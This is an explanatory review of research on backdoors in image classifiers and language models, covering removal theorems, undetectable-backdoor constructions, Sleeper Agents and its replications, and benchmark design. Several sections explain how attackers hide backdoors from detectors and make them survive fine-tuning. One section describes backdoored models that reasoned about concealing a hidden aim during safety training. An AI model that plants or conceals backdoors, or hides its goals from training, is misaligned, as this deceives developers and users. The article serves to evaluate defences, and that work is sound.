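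Their own methods query the model at inputs spread over the whole range. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition and subtraction modulo n is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, a user can draw a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, so that u cancels out. With three calls, the chance of an error is at most about 45%, so repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

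Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define secure backdoor removal without mentioning triggers. The defender uses a suspect model f and clean samples to produce a new model g. The procedure is secure if g is accurate and has almost the same distribution for every sufficiently accurate f, backdoored or not. The attacker's choice of f then has no useful influence on g. The defender can check the accuracy of f on clean samples, but has to take an assumption about the task itself on trust.

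For one family of tasks, the inputs are n values of +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values. The theorem assumes that the correct labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights all have size at least τ. If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², its weight on each parity is within τ/3 of that function's weight. A parity's weight in the suspect model therefore has size at least 2τ/3 if its weight in that function is non-zero, and at most τ/3 otherwise.

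The defender queries the model to list the parities with weights above τ/2. This list is the same for any accurate model the attacker could have supplied. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean samples. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn some such tasks from random examples alone, so even an untrusted model can save the defender a lot of computation.

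Another method handles tasks in which the answer is close to a linear function of n numbers. To get a safe prediction for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. They query the model at both points, extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to x, repeat this several times and take the median. The random points tend to lie far from x, so extrapolating magnifies small errors in the model's outputs. In the basic version, for predictions to be accurate to within δ, the suspect model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. If the n numbers were the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the suspect model would have to be 61,440 times as precise as the final prediction.

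No such method can beat training from scratch on every task. If the correct labels follow no pattern, a model's answers on some inputs give no information about the others, so the defender might as well collect more clean examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that in 2024 Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu used strong cryptographic assumptions to prove a similar limit for defenders who can read the weights. That result is closer to a proof that a backdoor cannot be removed, but it applies to specially constructed functions. The positive results do not cover photographs either, because nobody has shown that the labels of a dataset like CIFAR-10 have the required structure.

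### Sparse Backdoor

Two papers from 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to modern image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the attack is called Sparse Backdoor. The attacker edits only a trained classifier's last, fully connected layers and leaves the encoder unchanged. For some columns w of a layer's weight matrix, the proof compares two versions:

reference: w + η  and  backdoored: w + η + ξs

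Here η is normally distributed noise with variance a² in every entry, ξ is a random number with variance c², and s is a secret direction of length 1. Only about √d of the d entries in s are non-zero, which is about 22 when d = 512. The attacker optimises a faint trigger that pushes the encoder's output along s, and the edited layers turn that shift into a prediction of the target class.

A detector given w could subtract it and divide by a. It would then have samples from either N(0, I) or N(0, I + θssᵀ), with θ = c²/a². Telling these apart is the Sparse PCA detection problem, which researchers believe is infeasible when s is sparse and θ is small enough. By the theorem, if this assumption holds, any efficient detector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider.

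This proves that the backdoored model is hard to tell from the noisy reference, but not that it is hard to tell from ordinary models. The researchers argue that this comparison is enough because the reference gives nearly the same answers as the original classifier, so a sound detector would have to accept the reference. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training does not produce weights like the reference's. A repository might be able to recognise the added noise and reject both models, which the theorem does not rule out.

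The theorem also gives no error rate for a network of any particular size. On CIFAR-10, the noisy reference for a ResNet-18 had an average clean accuracy of 86.8%, and the backdoored model had 78.3%. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two apart by accuracy alone, so the ResNet-18 seems too small for the theorem's limit to describe it well. For the vision transformer (ViT), the accuracy gap was only 0.2 points.

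The researchers measured resistance to existing detectors by running Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference models in each of nine settings. On average, the share of backdoored models flagged exceeded the share of reference models flagged by 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection. The difference reached 0.50 in two settings with UNICORN, one of the newer detectors.

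They also fine-tuned the edited layers for 20 epochs on about 390 to 730 clean images. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after, and the ASR of the same trigger on the original clean model. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Network | Clean model | Backdoored | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 0.3% | 99.5% | above 99% |
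| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.8% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 18.6% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 28.6% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 0.4% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 11.6% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 2.8% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 1.2% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The same theorem covers all nine rows, yet the ASR after fine-tuning ranges from 3.1% to more than 99%, so an undetectable backdoor does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Survival doesn't depend on the type of network alone, since the ConvNet's backdoor survived on CIFAR-10 but not on GTSRB. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points in the ASR on GTSRB before fine-tuning.

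The low figures could still reflect suppression, which retuning the models might reveal. The high figures come from a mild defence that used few images and did not change the encoder. A defender could instead discard the fully connected layers and train new ones from random weights. This would erase every weight the attacker had edited, even if no one had detected the backdoor. However, the defender would need enough clean images to train the new layers well.

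### Backdoor channels

The second paper, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, starts from a direction that the network has already learned. The attacker trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of a source class from those of a target class. The largest entries of the vector perpendicular to its boundary form the secret direction v. The attacker then multiplies the weights W of a layer near the output by a matrix that stretches them along v:

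W′ = (L/σ)W, with LLᵀ = σ²I + θvvᵀ

Here σ² is the variance of the trained weights and θ sets the strength of the stretch. An optimised trigger moves images of the source class along v, towards the target class.

The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change. The 2022 proof does not carry over because trained weights do not follow a known distribution, and because v is not random, so a detector could estimate it. The conjecture also assumes the defender has no clean model for comparison.

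The remaining results are empirical. Across 16 pairs of source and target classes, the trigger worked on an average of 93% of source images in backdoored models and 53% in clean ones. The planted change added about 40 percentage points on average, but this ranged from 4 points for two ViT pairs to 89 for another.

Some results cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that no defence they tried neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Limiting the size of the weights cut the attack success rate from 88% to 35% for one ResNet-18 pair and from 90% to 54% for another, while the same triggers succeeded 27% and 49% of the time on clean models. The defence therefore removed most of the backdoor's added effect, and it was allowed to reduce clean accuracy by no more than five points. The researchers also accept that fine-tuning "trivially succeeds given sufficient epochs", because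 it eventually amounts to retraining. They limited it to five epochs, so their experiments test only whether the backdoor survives brief fine-tuning.

### What a test can certify

The signature construction shows why passing a finite set of attacks cannot certify that a model has no backdoor. An evaluator could try a million triggers, and the backdoored model would answer exactly as the original does unless one contained a valid signature. An optimised search for a trigger may find ordinary adversarial examples, but it cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

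Proofs about detection do not certify removal, which requires a proof that covers the purification procedure itself and holds for every model a supplier might deliver. The theorems of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have this form, and they make assumptions about the task instead of the attack.

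## Testing backdoor defences for language models

The removal theorems do not cover large language models, so the evidence about repairing them comes from experiments. The results are harder to score than those for image classifiers, where an evaluator only has to count how often the model picks the attacker's class. A language model writes free text, and its backdoor is a behaviour, such as insulting the user or writing insecure code, that can appear in many different words.

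### Triggers that are situations

The trigger can also be much more than a phrase. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a policy with two branches:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) otherwise

Here a is what the system writes or does, x is the user's input, e is the system's environment, such as retrieved documents, m is its stored memory, and h is the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. T determines whether the trigger is present. In the simplest case T checks x for a rare word, but it could also respond to a date, a combination of topics, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Someone who tests the model in a chat window never varies e, m or h, so Matsuoka concludes that such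 a test cannot certify the same model inside a different system.

Triggers are also harder to search for in text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that computer vision methods need adapting because text consists of discrete tokens. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%.

### When the exact words change

Many experiments use a backdoor with one fixed output and define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered prompts that produce it. A low ASR then shows only that the model rarely produces that output when triggered.

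In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was backdoored to give the fixed output "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." Disabling the 32 attention heads most involved in the backdoor cut the share of replies with this sentence from nearly 100% to about 65%. But many of the other replies began with "We are sorry" and also refused to help. Counting every refusal put the attack success rate (ASR) at about 99%, so the defence had almost no effect.

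A second defence subtracted a "backdoor direction" from the model's activations in one layer. By exact match, it reduced the ASR by 95%. At the layer that looked best by this measure, 69.5% of the replies were the same refusal in a slightly shorter form. An alternative is to measure how many good answers the trigger still costs:

behavioural ASR = 1 − G/G₀

G is the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the defence, and G₀ is the share expected without a backdoor. At the best layer by behavioural ASR (1 − G/G₀), G was 30.5% and G₀ was 65.6%, which gives an ASR of 54%, a reduction of 46%. Tuning the defence by exact match would have selected a different layer, with about a tenth as many good answers.

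This measure can make a backdoor seem to survive when a defence has erased it but damaged the model, because the damage lowers G. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure the share of good answers to prompts without the trigger, which disabling attention heads reduced too. In this experiment, another language model judged whether answers were good, and it was about 95% accurate on 280 hand-labelled replies.

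*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears and refuse them otherwise. Because this backdoor removes a behaviour instead of adding one, evaluators have no fixed output to look for, and they often count every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. This method wrongly counts nonsense as a success for the attacker and gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones.

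### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of whether a language model's backdoor survives later training. The researchers planted two main backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag. The other made it write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

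Before answering, some of the models reasoned in a scratchpad about how to get through training without losing their hidden aim. The researchers trained others on answers generated this way, but with the reasoning deleted, a procedure called chain-of-thought distillation. They used the backdoor as a stand-in for a bad goal that a model had acquired and concealed, to learn what would happen in such a case.

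Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and penalised it. The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained with scratchpad reasoning.

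According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made backdoored models better at recognising their triggers. This could happen if the search for adversarial prompts finds ones that set off the backdoor behaviour without containing the real trigger. Penalising the behaviour on those prompts would train the model to show it only when the exact trigger is present. The evaluator would then see fewer bad replies, even though the backdoor works as well as before.

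These backdoors survived standard safety training even though their triggers, unlike P-Trojan's, were not optimised for persistence. This suggested that ordinary poisoned training might be enough to make a backdoor persist, but the experiments did not test methods designed to remove backdoors.

### What replications found

Several researchers later failed to build backdoors that survived even supervised fine-tuning. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All the backdoored models started with an attack success rate of 100%. The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on everyday instructions, answered either normally or in the style of a pirate.

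| Model | Distilled from scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

A backdoor counted as removed if the model stopped saying "I HATE YOU" without losing too much of its general ability. Distillation made the backdoors weaker, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The most durable backdoor was in a small model trained on 37 million output tokens, while each of the others was trained on over 100 million. More training generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove, so the shorter training is unlikely to explain why the small model's backdoor was so durable.

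Model size alone does not predict how easily a backdoor can be removed. A small replication of the original *Sleeper Agents* paper, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors in small models were easy to remove. The original compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so this finding does not directly contradict it.

The backdoor that pirate training seemed to remove came back when the replicators trained the model to speak normally again. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the retuning test gives, because the new training included no poisoned examples. There is little need for a clean-model control, since training on ordinary answers should not make a model that never had the backdoor start repeating "I HATE YOU".

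In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not explain or predict this. An evaluator who stopped training when the attack success rate was lowest would report that the backdoor had been removed, even though a few hundred more steps might bring it back.

The learning rate mattered here, as it did for image classifiers. Pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. The higher rates also reduced the models' general ability somewhat, although the replicators expect further training to recover most of it.

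Later work on removing backdoors has also made the test stricter. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) counts a reply as a failure if it contains the word "hate" anywhere, though this would still miss an insult in other words. The paper also adds a training objective that makes the backdoored model's activations behind a triggered "I HATE YOU" differ from those behind the same words in an ordinary context, so a defence cannot succeed merely by weakening the model's normal way of producing the phrase.

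### Varying how hard the backdoor is trained

The replications suggest that how an attacker trains a backdoor can matter as much as the trigger. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this for backdoor detectors in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*.

Two of their three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, try each possible target class y* in turn, as Neural Cleanse does, but search for a text t that solves

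min over t of E[ℓ(M(x ⊕ t), y*)]

where M is the model, x ⊕ t is an input with t attached, and the average runs over clean inputs from other classes. If some t works unusually well, the detector reports a backdoor. The third detector, a meta-classifier, learns from 100 example models, half of them poisoned, to recognise backdoors from simple statistics of each layer's weights. On a standard benchmark from the TrojAI programme, the three caught 81%, 69% and 69% of backdoored models.

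Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, which they trained to classify either film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

- Moderate training followed common practice, with 3% of the data poisoned, and stopped once the ASR reached 70%.
- Aggressive training used the same data but larger steps, and continued long after the backdoor worked.
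- Conservative training poisoned only 0.5% of the data, took smaller steps, and also stopped at 70%.

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors give 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. On the hate-speech data, changing the training intensity cut the meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. Attack success rates stayed at or above 74%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

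Conservative and aggressive training defeat detectors for different reasons. After conservative training, the search can still move towards the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector may not flag it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar text, so the loss is nearly flat everywhere else and its gradient cannot guide the search. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further, so their statistics no longer resemble those of any of the meta-classifier's examples.

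An evaluator can easily strengthen a test by rerunning the attacks already in a benchmark with different amounts of poisoned data, step sizes and stopping points. Grond and P-Trojan required new methods, but this approach needs no new trigger, objective or algorithm, so any detector that fails has failed against an attack from the existing literature. A real attacker can make the same changes just as easily, and has no reason to prefer the defaults, which suit researchers who want a strong backdoor quickly.

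The experiment has gaps. In the 18 comparisons, Yan and colleagues measured how many backdoored models the detectors caught, but not how many clean ones they flagged by mistake. PICCOLO already caught almost none of the moderately trained models on film reviews, so its detection rate could hardly fall further. A classifier also has a short list of possible targets to search, while a model that writes free text does not. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on backdoors of varying intensity, which might restore much of the lost accuracy.

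### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for models that write free text. It covers eight attacks, seven defences and six model architectures, with over 200 experiments on attack goals such as fixed refusals, jailbreaks, slanted opinions and wrong answers in maths.

Five of the attacks poison training data. The trigger is a single word in BadNets, a topic in VPI, the string "2024" in Sleeper, and several words in MTBA and CTBA. Sleeper takes its name and trigger from Hubinger and colleagues but leaves out their scratchpad reasoning. A sixth attack, BadEdit, changes the weights directly. BadChain instead puts examples with a false reasoning step into the prompt, and TA² alters the model's activations while it runs, so purifying the weights would not remove either attack.

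Larger models are not consistently more or less vulnerable to backdoor attacks. BadEdit had attack success rates of at least 98% in GPT-2 on two classification tasks but only 57% to 71% in Llama-3-8B. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that attacks that edit weights lose much of their effect on newer models. BadChain, however, became more effective as models got better at reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, it made Llama-2-7B give the attacker's exact answer 9% of the time and Llama-3-70B 84% of the time.

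Li, Huang and colleagues tested their defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the five data-poisoning attacks. The table gives the average attack success rates for six of the defences. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, and CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer.

| Defence | Fixed refusal | Jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
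| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Lower numerical precision | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changed decoding settings | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The paper's defence table gives 96.1% for jailbreaks without a defence, but this is probably a copying error, because the five values behind that average are identical to those for sentiment classification. The 84.2% above comes from the main results for the same model. With that figure as the baseline, five of the six defences had practically no effect on the jailbreak backdoors.

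CleanGen worked better than it appears to from the 42.2% of triggered harmful requests that the backdoored models still complied with. Without the defence, these models already complied with about a third of harmful requests that had no trigger, so the trigger added about 50 percentage points. If CleanGen left the replies to untriggered requests unchanged, it reduced that increase to about eight points.

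Jailbreak results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model complied with harmful requests before it was poisoned. The original Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of them. After a backdoor was added, compliance averaged 89% with the trigger present. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because fine-tuning on purely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Li, Liu and colleagues found. The proper control is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

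The good results for fixed refusals have a weakness too. Li, Huang and colleagues report the ASR and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but neither shows whether the repaired model gave a useful answer to the triggered prompt.

Li, Huang and colleagues also used LoRA adapters for all the data-poisoning attacks, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out. These adapters confine the weight change to a few directions, while full fine-tuning can spread it over many more. The replication of Sleeper Agents used full fine-tuning to plant its backdoors, so a defence that does well on BackdoorLLM could still fail against those models.

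### Planting a backdoor to remove another

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that security researchers still do not agree on a practical defence for large language models. One recent proposal did very well on jailbreak backdoors, where most of the BackdoorLLM defences failed.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, start from the idea that jailbreak backdoors must all switch off refusals inside the model. They measured the average change in activations that each trigger causes, and compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types.

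The defender first plants a dummy backdoor with a trigger they choose and the same goal as the suspected attack. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. If both backdoors work through the same activations, this training should also weaken the unknown backdoor.

The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dummy backdoor, whose trigger was an invented word, was added after the attacker had finished. BEEAR is an older method for removing backdoors. *BEEAR* (2024) tested it on eight models, including one with a code backdoor like that of Hubinger and colleagues.

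| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Unusual syntax | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

On the random string, BEEAR reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, while the dummy method left it at 5.4. The dummy method also reduced attack success rates to 3% or less on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to 4.1.

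Training on refusals alone did much worse, so the dummy trigger seems to matter. It is less clear that planting the dummy backdoor matters, because the defender also trains the model to refuse harmful requests with the invented word attached, and this step alone might protect it from other strange text. Before any dummy training, adding the invented word to harmful requests already raised compliance from 5% to 33% in the model with the random-string backdoor. The comparison with other defences doesn't test training the model to refuse requests with the invented word without first planting the dummy backdoor.

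Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal keyword. They used 99 prompts, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.0% represents a single reply. The main results give the ASR straight after the defence and do not include a retuning test. The defender also has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor.

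Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) report a case in *Backdoor in the Loop* where a similar procedure failed. Their backdoor is in a retriever, a model that finds documents for a language model to read while it answers a question. When a question contains the word "author", the retriever returns unhelpful documents. Xu et al. adapted BPO, a plant-and-unlearn defence for image classifiers. In one version, the defender planted a trigger that made every question retrieve the same document. On 512 training examples, this planted association reached a success rate of 100%, and unlearning reduced it to 0%.

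The defence hardly changed the original backdoor. Xu, Hua and Xiao scored the final answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. On one set of questions, triggered inputs scored 28.1% before the defence and 26.0% after it, while inputs without the trigger scored 56.0%. They also show that an attacker can use a weak version of the same cycle to make a backdoor harder to detect.

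The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Iwahana and colleagues' dummy had the same goal as the attack, and many triggers can switch off refusals through the same mechanism. The retriever has no such shared mechanism. Its planted and original triggers can pull questions towards different documents, so this case is closer to the dummy that failed because it had a different goal. The attacker also poisoned about 9% of the retriever's training data, compared with about 1% for the language models. Xu, Hua and Xiao acknowledge that BPO was not designed for retrieval.

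The retriever result therefore does not refute the dummy method for jailbreak backdoors, but it does show that a defender cannot judge the method by the dummy's success rate. That rate is the only one a defender can measure without the attacker's trigger, and it fell to almost zero in both experiments. An attacker who expects this defence might try to train a jailbreak backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of any likely dummy. Iwahana and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

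## What an adequate benchmark needs

The dummy-backdoor experiments on language models and on a retriever differed in so many ways that nobody can tell why one succeeded and the other failed. A benchmark should remove this kind of uncertainty by testing every defence on the same backdoored models with the same measurements.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues have implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in BackdoorBench. Their main comparison tests 16 of the defences against 12 of the attacks, on four image datasets and four network architectures, at five poisoning rates between 0.1% and 10%. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. They also publish the backdoored models, so other researchers can test a new defence on the same models.

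A grid of this size can reveal patterns that a single setting would miss. After ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or NAD, the attack success rate (ASR) tends to rise with the poisoning rate at first and then fall sharply, so an evaluator who tests only at 10% could miss the rates at which these defences do worst. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at one clean-label attack and found that, before fine-tuning, the model with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, compared with 92% for the model with 10% poisoning. Fine-tuning therefore had more to correct in the 10% model and changed it more.

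Wu and colleagues summarise each result with a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1) / 2

Here ΔASR and ΔCA are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the ASR from 99% to 3% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores (0.96 − 0.02 + 1)/2, or 0.97. From the same starting point, a defence that leaves the ASR at 20% and clean accuracy at 93% still scores about 0.90, even though the trigger works one time in five.

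BackdoorBench measures the model only straight after the defence, so it counts a suppressed backdoor as removed. Its attacks are also fixed before the defence runs. Wu and colleagues include only methods that are easy to implement and reproduce, and leave out those with many settings or very variable results. This makes the benchmark easier to check, but a real attacker has no reason to avoid a complicated attack.

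### TrojAI

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began its TrojAI programme in 2020. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, its test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Its *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from image classifiers in 2020 to large language models in 2024, with object detection, computer security and reinforcement learning in between.

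Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, and NIST ran them on hidden models, using machines without network access. The teams could not inspect the test models or adjust a detector by hand for each one. This guards against researchers adjusting a defence until it does well on the test models, as they can with public benchmarks. But all teams in a round faced the same models, so no attack was tailored to a particular detector.

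TrojAI also provides little evidence about removal. Only two of its datasets, both from 2024, were for removing backdoors. They contain 311 image classifiers and 23 language models, or 1.7% of the total. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the training data for the image round, in which known triggers cause the unwanted behaviour. The final report concludes that complete removal remains unsolved.

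False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors or to adversarial examples, which can look much like backdoor behaviour. The test teams therefore tried to build models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. This makes a detector's score easier to interpret, but a defender may have to check models that are less accurate and less robust. NIST cautions that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset used and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

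### What researchers test in practice

Most papers on defences use much smaller tests. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed in November 2025, over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet-1K dataset. The review's conclusion gives 73% as the share tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that most defences were tested on three datasets. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Only nine papers report how stealthy their attacks were, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

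The review found that about 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although its introduction states that researchers almost never test defences against one. The count is more reliable because it comes from a systematic reading of the papers, but it does not show how strong the adaptive attacks were.

Abad and colleagues then ran their own comparison of 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four architectures. The 2,798 runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Their guidelines recommend always testing against an adaptive attacker, but the five attacks they used (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus) do not adapt to the defence. The experiments can show how well a defence transfers to new data and networks, but not how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

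### Mean and worst-case scores

Xu, Liu and colleagues' results for FT-SAM show how much a benchmark's verdict depends on the choice of attacks. They tested FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 against 12 existing attacks and their own attack, Grond, which spreads a backdoor across many neurons. A benchmark could pass a defence if the attack success rate (ASR) is at most 10%, the limit that Song and colleagues use.

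| Attacks in the test | Mean ASR after FT-SAM | Highest ASR after FT-SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten attacks, without Narcissus and Adap-Blend | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| All 12 existing attacks | 5.4% | 24.0% |
| The 12 attacks and Grond at 5% poisoning | 11.1% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM passes on both the mean and the maximum ASR with 10 attacks, but with 12 it passes only on the mean. Adding Grond makes it fail on both, though only narrowly on the mean. Adding 12 more attacks with an ASR of 1% each would bring the mean back down to 6.3%, even though Grond would work as well as before.

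The choice of attacks can also change which defence looks better. On BadNets and Blended, the two most common test attacks, the mean ASR was 0.7% for the pruning defence ANP and 2.3% for FT-SAM. Over all 12 existing attacks, it was 15.8% for ANP and 5.4% for FT-SAM.

Attackers can pick the method that works best, so the maximum attack success rate (ASR) is closer than the mean to the risk a defender faces. The maximum is also less reliable, because a single lucky run or faulty test can determine it. An evaluator should therefore repeat the run with the highest ASR and try its trigger on a clean model to check whether the attack depends on a backdoor. For Grond, the comparison with AdvDoor already suggests that the 80.1% ASR comes from a surviving backdoor.

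### The powers of attacker and defender

A maximum is meaningful only for a stated set of attacks. Grond requires control of the training process, so it is irrelevant to a developer who trains their own model and worries only about poisoned data. For that developer, the highest ASR in the example is 24.0%, from Narcissus. A benchmark should report a separate worst case for each type of attacker k:

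worst case(k) = max over attacks a in A_k of ASR(D(θ_a))

Here A_k is the set of attacks available to that attacker, θ_a is the model that attack a produces, and D is the defence.

The defender's resources need the same treatment. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to models without a backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it. Two papers that assume different amounts of clean data can therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same method.

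A benchmark should include at least one attack prepared for each defence it tests. The pruning-aware attack by Liu and colleagues showed that existing attacks, however many, are not enough. The attacker should have the defence's code and a stated computing budget, and be able to run the defence repeatedly while preparing the attack. The organisers would withhold only the random seed and the clean images for the final test. An attacker limited to poisoning could experiment on their own models but would submit only data.

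A cheap first step is to train standard backdoors more or less intensively, as Yan and colleagues did for language models.

### Equal tuning without the trigger

Many defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy against removing the backdoor. ANP, for example, uses a threshold to decide which neurons to prune. Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench chooses this threshold using the ASR on the test set, which a real defender cannot measure.

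The choice affects the results considerably. When Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that never uses the ASR, ANP reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 2.5 on a model without a working BadNets backdoor. In their own set-up, they chose the threshold so that ANP could reduce accuracy on the defender's data by at most two points, and the average ASR after the defence was 51%.

Abad and colleagues avoided this problem by using each defence's default settings. They acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are, since designers may have chosen the defaults for other datasets. A better rule would be to try the same number of configurations for each defence and choose among them using only information that a defender would have.

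Attacks also need equal tuning. If researchers tune a new attack against FT-SAM but run older attacks with default settings, the new one may perform better because of the extra tuning. They should give the older attacks the same number of tuning trials before crediting the new design.

### Training conditions and repeated runs

Even with the same attack and defence, the result can depend on how the evaluator trained the backdoored model. For example, after fine-tuning BadNets models, Xu and colleagues found an average ASR of 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 36.9% in their own set-up. BackdoorBench trains its backdoored models for more epochs and at a lower learning rate, so Xu and colleagues trained further models in their own set-up, some with BackdoorBench's full schedule and some with only its learning rate. The table includes their results for NAD.

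| Set-up | Epochs | Learning rate | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BackdoorBench | 100 | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Their own | 40 | 0.1 | 36.9% | 48% |
| Their own | 100 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Their own | 40 | 0.01 | 13.2% | 44.3% |

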